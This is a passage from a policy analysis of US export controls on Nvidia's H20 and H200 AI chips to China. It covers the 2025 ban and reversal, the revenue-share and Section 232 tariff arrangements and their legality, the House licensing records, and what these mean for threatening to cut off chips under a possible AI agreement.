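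Lutnick also explained the April ban by saying that the administration thought the H20 was "a pretty powerful chip" when it came into office, but that the H20 was now only Nvidia's fourth-best and comparable to Huawei's best, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). But the H20's standing had changed very little since April. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had reportedly sold out a year ahead by October 2024, so the H20 was already well behind when the administration banned it. In June Bessent still called it "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip". By 13 August he said it raised no national security issue, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

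Officials had changed their assessment of the H20 much faster than the chip or Huawei had changed. They may have been sincere, since Huang had been making his case to them for months and could have persuaded them without new facts. But Lutnick also said that China could buy the chips "if things are going well with China". That condition is inconsistent with the argument that selling H20s strengthens America's position against Huawei, which would apply when relations were bad too.

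Later events make it more plausible that the reversal reflected a real change of view. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). The argument about competition from Huawei therefore persisted after the summer's bargaining, whatever first made it attractive.

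On balance, China's hold on minerals better explains why Washington was willing to give up a recent technology control. Huang's campaign better explains why the H20 was included and when the announcement came. The change of view looks more like a product of that campaign than an independent cause. The reversal is hard to explain by Nvidia's money alone, because the company failed to prevent the ban in April, when it had more H20 sales to lose than in July.

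### How good was the H20?

Sacks called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip", and Lutnick stressed that Nvidia wasn't selling China its best, second-best or third-best product. Both descriptions are fair if the H20 is compared with other Nvidia chips for training, the process of building a model from data. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and Nvidia had heavily cut the H20's arithmetic speed.

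Fast memory can make up for slow arithmetic when a chip runs a finished model, which is called inference. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Nvidia left the H20 with very fast memory. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress in the week of the ban, found the chip 20 per cent faster at inference than the H100, which the United States had barred from China since 2022.

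Analysts disagree about whether inference matters as much as training. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht argues that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, and that controls had until then aimed to prevent China from building one. Leicht argues that China would take an H20 ban as a sign that Washington now wanted to hold back its growth in general. The Institute for Progress replies that developers now use inference to build models as well as run them. They use existing models to generate training data, and they train reasoning models by having them attempt problems many times. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, also reportedly used H20s to train a large model from scratch, though this would have been slow.

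The Institute for Progress has the stronger argument, at least for the reasoning models that were driving progress in 2025. Leicht's distinction between building and running a model was sound when Nvidia designed the H20, but it was breaking down by the time Washington had to decide.

Bessent's claim that Huawei had an equivalent chip has less support. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, was about 60 per cent as fast as the H100 at inference, or half as fast as the H20. Kessler estimated in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. At half the H20's speed, those would equal 100,000 H20s, whereas Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, earlier in the year. Rhodium Group notes that some outside estimates of Huawei's output were 700,000 or more, but even 700,000 chips would have covered little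 more than a quarter of the orders. Under BIS rules, a foreign substitute counts only if it is available in "sufficient quantities".

The April ban had a sounder technical basis than the reversal did. The Institute for Progress calculated that buyers would have had to spread those 1.3 million chips over almost 500 separate data centres to avoid creating anything that American rules define as a supercomputer. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, used a looser threshold that still implies nearly 300. AI companies want their chips in one place, so officials were reasonable to worry about supercomputers.

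### The objections

Moolenaar had strongly supported the ban. In a letter to Lutnick of 18 July, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could make for itself in large numbers, and that comparing it with other American chips was "the wrong comparison". He asked what had changed since the ban and how many H20s the department expected to let through.

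Moolenaar proposed limiting the chips sold to China to a level slightly above what Chinese companies could currently make, with the limit rising as they improved. Lutnick had told CNBC that the aim was "to keep one step ahead" of what China could build. Their stated policies were nearly the same, but they disagreed about whether the H20 was one step ahead of Huawei or several. Huawei's production figures support Moolenaar's view that it was several.

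Twenty security specialists, several of them former officials, wrote to Lutnick ten days later. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, they wrote that the H20 was "not an outdated AI chip" and that they fully expected China's military to use it. They also argued that each H20 used memory and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American buyers.

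Nvidia called the criticism "misguided", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). The company said the H20 would not improve anyone's military capabilities, and that the government had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction". The government could see who was buying the chips, but Nvidia's statement did not address how anyone would check what the buyers did with them.

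Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, objected to bargaining over export controls at all. He wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls a negotiable part of trade, and that "they have finally succeeded." He expected American allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales to China if Washington would trade its restrictions away.

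### What came of it

Very few of the chips reached China. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in late July to ask about possible "backdoors" in the H20. Officials were soon pressing Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In August Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if the political problems cleared up, but they did not. Colette Kress, its finance chief, later said large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitical tension and growing competition in China, according to TrendForce.

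Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts total revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, roughly what Nvidia had been selling to China every day before the ban.

The trade explanation fits poorly with Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy the H20, since a government that had bargained for the chip would not normally discourage its purchase. Perhaps Beijing cared more about establishing that such controls were negotiable, as Padilla thought, or wanted the option of buying the chips later. Or perhaps Huang had convinced American negotiators that the US would give up little by allowing the sales, and they offered a concession that Beijing never valued much.

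Washington banned the H20 because the chip might go into Chinese supercomputers, then lifted the ban without any Chinese commitment about supercomputers or any other use of AI. Bessent, Lutnick and Sacks talked about magnets, Huawei and the age of the chip, but none of them said that China had done anything to reduce the original danger. This is worrying for a snapback clause. If Washington restored a ban after China broke an AI agreement, Beijing would have reason to think it could get the ban lifted by restricting some unrelated supply, without going back to the agreement.

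The comparison has limits. Beijing had broken no AI agreement in April 2025, so the ban was not a punishment, and the government never told China what it would have to do to get the chips back, whereas an agreement could set such a condition in advance. The April restriction was also unusually easy to undo because it rested on letters to individual companies rather than a published rule. In August, BIS kept the licence requirement and started approving applications.

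## Does a share of the revenue give the government a reason to keep sales going?

A share of the revenue does give the government a reason to keep sales going, but so far it is a weak one. Nvidia says it never paid the 15 per cent share of H20 revenue that Trump announced in August 2025. The 25 per cent tariff on the H200 raised perhaps $0.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about what the federal government collects in an hour. But if licensed sales grew to $50 billion a year, the tariff could raise $12.5 billion a year.

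### The 15 per cent that Nvidia did not pay

On 11 August 2025, a few days after BIS began issuing H20 licences, Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent of its revenue from Chinese customers. Jensen Huang talked him down to 15 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue* (2025). AMD was to pay the same share of its MI308 revenue from China. McKay estimated in *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* that the deal could bring in over $1 billion a quarter if sales returned to earlier levels. That estimate is about right, since Nvidia had been on course to sell $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban, and 15 per cent of that is just under $1.1 billion.

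The government never put the arrangement into law. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), a BIS official said the licences did not list the payment as a condition. Gordon reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors at the end of August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of a 15 per cent share but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned shareholders that any such request "may subject us to litigation" and could help competitors that did not have to pay.

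In December 2026 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees under oath that the company had refused to pay the government a share of the revenue. He recalled saying, "We're not going to do that because there's no regulation, no statute" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Nvidia paid nothing on the few chips it shipped. It would have owed about $9 million on the roughly $60 million of sales under the August licences.

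Teter's account is hard to reconcile with the reports that Huang had agreed to pay. Perhaps Huang agreed in principle, and his lawyers then waited for a rule that never came. Either way, BIS issued licences without getting the money, so payment can't have been a strict condition.

### How the tariff works

Trump first asked for 50 per cent of Nvidia's H200 sales in China. Huang suggested 15 and accepted 25 when Trump settled on it, according to Huang's testimony as reported by Cameron (2026) in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Huang gave these figures in an interview in which he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter described the talks as less of a negotiation, saying that Trump asked how fees of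 5, 10, 15 or 25 per cent would affect Nvidia's business and Huang explained. Teter also said the stated reason for the H200 fee was that more money should go to the Treasury, according to Bardella's summary of the transcript, *THE AGENDA* (2026).

This time the administration found a legal basis for the payment. It devised the tariff after Teter objected to a direct payment, according to The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, a newsletter that relied on a Democratic congressman's account. Trump imposed it on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. An H200 now reaches China in four steps:

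1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings it to the United States.
2. American customs charges 25 per cent of its value.
3. An independent American laboratory tests the chip, or a sample from the same batch.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under a BIS licence.

Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export. Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), rules out such refunds. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public bodies, and it lets the commerce secretary exempt other uses. That leaves little to tax except chips on their way abroad. In a law firm's briefing, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026) conclude that the tariff apparently applies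 only to such chips.

Testing does not explain why the chips are routed through the United States. If the laboratory needs only a sample, Nvidia could send it a few chips and ship the rest straight from Taiwan to China. But direct shipments still face a presumption of denial, as Covington noted, so every chip has to pass through American customs.

### Is either charge legal?

Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. A 15 per cent payment in return for licences looks like such a fee. A tariff is a separate charge under a separate law, so the government can argue that BIS charges nothing for licences.

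No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Defenders of the tariff can say that it doesn't match the licences exactly, since it might fall on some chips for domestic use and would not fall on chips made in the United States and sold to China. Opponents can answer that "in connection with" is a broad phrase, and that the tariff and the licensing rule took effect on the same day to carry out the same deal. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government has only moved collection of the fee from licensing to customs. She seems right, since the exemptions leave almost nothing else to tax.

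The tariff also has to fit Section 232. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the section allows charges on imports. In February 2026 the court ruled that an emergency powers law does not authorise tariffs, and cited Section 232 as a law that does. But the section gives the president power to "adjust the imports" of a product that threatens national security, and the threat the commerce secretary identified was dependence on foreign chips. The United States fully makes only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. Taxing chips that are re-exported to China does little to reduce that dependence, and those chips enter the country only because BIS's licensing policy requires it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the administration may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows the reverse. Defenders reply that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips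 in America, which would reduce the dependence, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway on tariffs.

Routing H200s through the United States strengthens the government's position on the fee ban but weakens it under the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." The government could argue that H20s were not exports from any state because they went from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, but H200s do leave from the United States. The government's best answer is that it taxes H200s when they enter the country. But the Supreme Court has twice struck down taxes on insurance for export shipments because they burdened exporting itself, and a compulsory stop at customs seems at least as closely tied to exporting as an insurance policy.

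A charge on exports can be constitutional if it pays for a government service and roughly matches the exporter's use of that service. A percentage of a chip's value does not appear to meet that test. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*, the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports in 1998 because it "bears the indicia of a tax", although Congress had called it a user fee. Congress could amend the fee ban and Section 232 to fix the problems they pose, but it cannot authorize a tax on exports.

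### Who could sue?

The companies that pay have little reason to sue, because if a court struck down the tariff, the government could stop granting licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026 over the arrangement, but they asked only to see its records. In March, the Congressional Research Service was uncertain whether anyone had standing, the legal right to sue, which requires an injury caused by the challenged action.

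Dong is more optimistic. She lists rival chip sellers in China, cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, American AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, and customers who would wait longer for their own chips. They would argue that the government granted the licences because of the payment, so the payment caused their losses. Trump's remarks about the H20 support this argument: "If I'm going to do that, I want [Huang] to pay us." But the government had promised the H20 licences in July, before news of any payment, and it issued them even though Nvidia did not pay. The argument is stronger for the H200, because Trump announced the permission and the 25 per cent share together.

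The 2018 act also protects BIS from most of the usual legal challenges to agency decisions. Dong argues that courts can still intervene when an agency violates a specific and clear prohibition, or when the claim is based on the Constitution.

States such as California could have a simpler legal case, because the tariff cuts Nvidia's taxable profit, and therefore their tax revenue, whatever the reason for the licences. If a state won, Nvidia might keep its licences and pay no tariff. That would remove t, the government's share, from the decision rule in the first section and make it a little easier to cut off sales later.

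### How much money is at stake?

A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of licensed sales comes to $0.6 billion for the quarter, but the true sum may be much lower. Customs normally values goods at the price the importer paid, not the price at which it later sells them. If Nvidia imports H200s at roughly what they cost to make and earns its usual gross margin of 75 per cent, the tariff applies to a quarter of the sale price, and the government gets about 6 per cent of the revenue, or $150 million. The value Nvidia declares is unclear. Any tariff that Nvidia bears also lowers its taxable profit, so the Treasury loses up to 21 cents in corporate tax for each dollar of tariff it collects.

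The government does not seem to have published the tariff's receipts. They must have been tiny until the summer, because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November.

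Customs collects the tariff when a chip enters the United States, even if Nvidia has not yet sold it. If 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, as one report says, and had come by the legal route, the tariff would have brought in up to $3.6 billion more. But the 600,000 count looks too high, because the Commerce Department had approved sales of only about 580,000 H200s in all, according to files that a House committee released in November.

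The table compares the tariff with total federal revenue, which was about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. The $100 billion row uses Huang's latest estimate of the Chinese market that Nvidia has "left behind". That is twice his August 2025 estimate.

| Licensed sales | Tariff on full sale price | Tariff on manufacturing cost | Highest share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4bn in a quarter | $0.6bn | $0.15bn | 0.05% |
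| $50bn a year | $12.5bn | $3.1bn | 0.24% |
| $100bn a year | $25bn | $6.3bn | 0.48% |

Even $12.5 billion is less than the federal government borrows in a typical week, but it could still change a close decision. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that chipmakers can resell 80 per cent of the chips, but that sales are $50 billion. Without the tariff, a cut-off costs $7 billion, less than the $12 billion security gain, so the government reimposes controls. The tariff raises the cost to $19.5 billion, so the government lets sales continue.

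That calculation assumes that officials value a dollar of tariff revenue as much as a dollar of security. In this example, the tariff changes the decision only if they value a dollar of revenue at 40 cents of security or more. They may well value it less, because the money goes into the general Treasury and BIS would not lose any of its budget if the sales stopped. The security gain would probably also be larger than $12 billion if so many chips were involved. But Trump bargained over the percentage himself, and he might be reluctant to end a deal he regards as his own, regardless of how much it brings in.

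The tariff could also give Nvidia less reason to lobby against a cut-off. If Nvidia bears the whole tariff, it keeps 75 cents of each dollar of licensed sales to China, so it would rather sell the same chip at the same price to an American customer. It would then lose less money if sales to China were cut off.

The government earns no tariff on chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or buy from smugglers, so tariff income gives it no reason to protect that access. The November 2026 limits on renting therefore don't show whether tariff income would discourage Washington from restricting sales. The tariff might even give Washington a slight reason to push Chinese customers from rented chips to licensed ones.

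ZTE is a closer test of whether money the government has already received can make it harder to reimpose controls. In 2018 Congress would have had to return ZTE's payments if it restored the ban. Ending H200 sales would cost the Treasury only future tariffs, unless a court ordered refunds. If Congress tried to end the sales by law, its budget office might count the lost tariffs as a cost, but an administration acting on its own would not face that obstacle.

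### Does payment turn a security rule into a price?

Many critics of the 15 per cent deal objected more to the principle than to the amount. Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the government should not allow sales of the H20 if it was a security risk, and had no reason to impose the extra charge if it was not (Oelofse (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*).

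A third possibility is that a sale carries a modest risk worth accepting for enough money, much as a government may tax pollution without banning it. But the money does not make the chips any safer, and the rate of such a tax should depend on the harm. By Teter's account, Trump was instead asking what each rate would do to Nvidia's business.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, warned that the deal would tell China and American allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". The deal also gave companies something new to offer the government. Huang testified that Nvidia would pay the same 25 per cent on Blackwell chips if the government asked, and that selling them to China would be good for America. If his estimate of the market is right, the Treasury could receive up to $25 billion a year. The fee may therefore do more to help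 companies win further relief than to protect the relief they have.

In August 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, Gordon reported. In December, Trump said the approach used for Nvidia would also apply to AMD, Intel and others. So far it seems to have spread only among chipmakers, a narrower group than Bessent suggested.

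It would be more troubling if the government bought part of Nvidia. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about it, according to Cameron. As a shareholder, the government would lose money whenever Nvidia's share price fell, including after a cut-off in sales that alarmed investors but did the company little lasting harm.

The American tobacco settlement of 1998 shows how far income can change a government's behaviour. Cigarette companies agreed to pay the states sums that depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from dozens of states, many of which had sued the industry in the 1990s, then supported a smaller bond. But those states had budgeted for the money, and some had borrowed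 against it, whereas the chip tariff has not yet produced a steady income that the government could budget for.

Cigarette taxes are a more encouraging comparison, because governments have kept raising them even though higher prices discourage smoking. They have done so partly because a higher rate can bring in more money from fewer smokers. The president can likewise change the chip tariff at any time, and in his proclamation he asked the commerce secretary for a market update by July 2026 to help him decide whether to do so. A higher tariff could be a useful penalty, short of a ban, for a minor Chinese violation.

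After a serious breach, the government might be tempted to raise its share of the revenue instead of reimposing controls. At 50 per cent, Trump's opening demand for the H200, $50 billion of sales would bring in up to $25 billion a year. Officials could say they had punished China, and the Treasury would collect more than before, but Chinese companies willing to pay would still get the chips.

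## What did the approval of H200 sales show?

By May 2026 BIS had approved the export of almost 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but records from 11 May list none of them as shipped. The chipmakers' main difficulty had shifted from getting Washington's permission in 2025 to getting Beijing's in 2026. H200 sales brought in too little money to be a good test of whether revenue makes it harder for Washington to reimpose controls. But the approvals show how far officials were willing to loosen the controls, and how little leverage a threat to cut off chips provides when the buyer is holding back.

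### From the truce to the H200

At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they held at least half the shares. Until then, a listed company could easily avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October, and on 10 November BIS suspended the rule for a year.

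The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, when the rule would have returned automatically, as a snapback might be designed to do. But a few days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which kept the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China then extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) describes that extension as part of the consensus from the latest trade talks, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also ties the American extension to the truce.

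The affiliates rule's return date gave Washington something to bargain with but did not bind it, because BIS could change the date without notice or public comment. The rule covers far more than AI chips, so chipmakers' revenue is an unlikely reason for the extension.

On 8 December 2025, four weeks after the suspension began, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent of the sales. By BIS's measure of processing performance, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which his administration had banned in April.

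Trade bargaining explains this decision less well than it explains the H20 reversal. Trump gave domestic reasons for the policy, although it followed trade negotiations and he said that Xi had responded positively. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Beijing also showed little interest in the H200, if it was meant as a concession. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that by mid-January David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the chip.

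Lobbying is a better explanation. Jensen Huang lobbied intensely before the decision, according to a report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Lobbying also fits Trump's reported view that Huawei already offered comparable systems, because Huang had been warning officials about Huawei all year. But Huang also wanted to sell Blackwell chips, and those stayed off limits.

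### Which conditions could slow the sales later?

BIS published its new policy in January 2026. The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), says that Trump allowed the sales "to strengthen national security". BIS will consider an application case by case only if the exporter meets several conditions, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out in detail. A government could use some of these conditions to slow the trade without banning it.

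The performance limits exclude Blackwell. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design another chip for China to fit the limits, as it did with the A800 and H20. The permission to sell also loses value as newer chips appear, unless BIS writes another rule. These conditions limit the quality of the chips China can buy, but not the quantity.

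Under the volume cap, an exporter must have shipped at least two chips to users in the United States for every one it ships to China or Macau. The House records described below cover about 580,000 H200s. To deliver them all, Nvidia would need to have supplied about 1.16 million to American users. If the other 300,000 or so licensed chips were all MI325Xs, AMD would need to have supplied about 600,000 to American users, which is a lot for a chip that sells far less than Nvidia's.

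The cap should also become more restrictive over time, because American customers are moving to newer chips, so the total that sets the limit will stop growing. BIS could tighten it further by lowering the percentage. A cut from 50 to 10 per cent could serve as punishment for a minor Chinese violation.

The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay American customers' chips or divert factory capacity from them. While chips are scarce, BIS could refuse almost any application on the grounds that an American customer is waiting. But the condition depends on the chip market, not on China's behavior. It lets sales through in a glut, when Nvidia would most want to keep them, and blocks them only in a shortage, when Nvidia could easily find other buyers.

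Testing gives officials a place to stop the chips before they leave the United States. Before each shipment, a US laboratory must confirm in writing that the chips perform as the licence application said. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, no Chinese owners and no financial tie to the exporter or the buyer. BIS therefore learns of every shipment while it is still in the country, so after a breach officials could hold the next one instead of trying to turn back a ship. The test does not show how a customer will use the chips.

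Finally, the exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that nobody in the deal is on BIS's lists of restricted buyers. The Chinese recipient must vet its own customers and secure the site, and the exporter must name the remote users it knows of in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. These checks would let BIS cut off a single company by adding it to the Entity List while others kept buying. That would be a suitable response to a violation by one laboratory, but less effective against one by the Chinese state, which could turn to the companies that still had chips.

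Most of this rests on the exporter's word. BIS can reject a certification it doesn't believe, but it has to want to.

### What the House records show

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's licensing records for the H200 and similar chips from December 2025 through May 2026. Companies asked to send 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about 26 per cent, in 21 applications. The committee called this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 act in its statement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). As of 11 May, the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped", according to a Washington Examiner report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

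Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which together make up 31 per cent of the total approved. Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review (AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)).

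The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, because the rule depends on BIS's own lists and the Pentagon keeps a separate one. Inquisitr noted that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. But BIS could still have turned these companies down if it had shared the Pentagon's view of them.

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, was more worried about two other companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Nvidia had named in its applications. He called them "fake companies" and suspected them of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and ties to companies under US sanctions. Mast did not say outright that BIS had approved sales to them. Every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low", which is hard to believe if two of the companies had empty offices. The suspended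 affiliates rule might have applied to them, depending on who owned them.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS had approved the applications "with little scrutiny". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, concluded the opposite because BIS had approved only about one chip in four. The approval rate is weak evidence, because a company that expects BIS to cut its request will ask for more than it needs, and the volume cap would have ruled out many of the chips anyway. Some applications may also have been pending in May. The uniform "low" ratings are better evidence, and they support Meeks's view.

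Rasgon also thought the approvals were "not that many" and called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" beside the whole market. That is right for Nvidia's investors, but the approvals are significant for China's computing power. In six months BIS licensed more than four times as many chips as its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had expected Huawei to make in all of 2025.

Senior officials described the limit in different ways. On 13 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Trump had "made it very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Bessent's description is therefore consistent with the approvals only if memory is ignored when comparing the chips,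 but the January rule takes memory into account.

### Pressure on the licensing staff

On the day the committee released the records, news spread of a report that Kessler, the head of BIS, had in recent months pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Stanciuc writes that two of them said Kessler had told staff to approve some exports over the objections of other departments.

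A BIS spokesperson responded to the records by telling CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". The Commerce Department pointed to the extra security requirements in the January rule. Neither statement contradicts the report, since Kessler could have consulted the other departments and then overruled them. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year, with strict conditions and limited volumes.

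The report and the House records may concern different licences. The records end in May, and the report's reference to "recent months" before November suggests later licences. By July the government had extended access to a wider group of Chinese buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that Nvidia had captured Kessler. The other departments could have appealed as far as the president, but he had announced these sales himself, so an appeal must have looked pointless. An official carrying out the president's policy might well hurry his staff without prompting from Nvidia.

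The approval of H200 sales showed that review by other departments is a weak safeguard when the head of BIS knows what the White House wants. The president could get licences refused just as quickly by instructing staff to do so. Snapback after a breach would therefore depend mostly on the president and a few appointees, the people Huang spent 2025 trying to persuade.

### Why so few chips arrived

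Washington caused some of the early delay by requiring tests and paperwork for each sale, even after BIS had cleared the buyer. Quaggin reported that Kessler still called the quantity shipped "trivial" in July.

By autumn the delay was mostly on the Chinese side. The 600,000 or so H200s in Hong Kong were waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is slightly more than the number in the House records, but BIS seems to have granted more licences after May, so the higher count is possible.

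H200s could easily get stuck in Hong Kong, because American export rules treat it as part of China, so a licence for China covers it, while Beijing's import controls apply at the mainland border. James reported in August that Chinese companies each had American permission for up to 100,000 H200s, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

Beijing was rationing the chips, not banning them. In July, according to a report relayed by AsiaOne, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models. Beijing wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This guaranteed sales for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers in the part of the market where they were most competitive, and let the leading laboratories use American chips for the work that Chinese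 chips did worst.

The companies themselves wanted many more H200s. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier, even though the chip came out in 2023. Three people told Reuters that some buyers had gone around the restrictions and obtained small quantities through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American export rules.

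### Threatening a buyer that is already refusing

If Beijing will admit only 200,000 H200s, a cut-off can deny it only that many, so the other 680,000 that Washington approved add nothing to the threat. Those approvals would also have been a poor reward for Chinese cooperation, since Beijing was not going to use them.

The way Beijing divided up the work weakens the threat further. A Chinese company that runs its models on domestic chips can keep serving customers after an American cut-off, but it loses the ability to expand its training with the best hardware it can legally buy. That loss is still significant because the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips haven't matched. An AI agreement would probably focus mainly on training, so the threat keeps some force where it matters most.

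Beijing and the Chinese companies that buy chips also have different interests. A cut-off would hurt the companies much more than Beijing's import policy would imply, and they might lobby Beijing to keep an agreement that gave them chips. But they may not have much influence. In 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which are among the largest companies in China, badly wanted H200s, and Beijing still held most of the chips at the border.

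Washington could strengthen its threat by offering chips that Beijing would find harder to refuse, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In October, Blackwell servers were selling unofficially for more than 20 million yuan each, over three times the price of an H200 server. But Washington would also regret selling these chips the most if China then broke the agreement.

### Cancelling licences before anyone uses them

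Licences for undelivered chips should be easier to cancel than an established trade. Coate and Morris argue that spending makes companies want to keep a policy, but most of that spending had not yet happened for the H200. Nvidia had left the sales out of its forecasts, and in November it stopped shipping the chips although it still held licences.

A cancellation would cost Nvidia some money. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have sold for about $24,000 each, and Nvidia made them at its usual margin, they cost about $3.6 billion to produce, not far below the $4.5 billion it wrote off after the H20 ban. Nvidia's reported sales are too small to include most of these chips, so it probably still owns them. But it could look for buyers elsewhere, so it would most likely respond to a cancellation by asking for time to sell them off.

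AMD may have more to lose than Nvidia relative to its size, because it has roughly a third of the licensed chips and a much smaller business. On the day the records came out, AMD's shares fell 7.7 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for Nvidia and 2.2 per cent for the Nasdaq index, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

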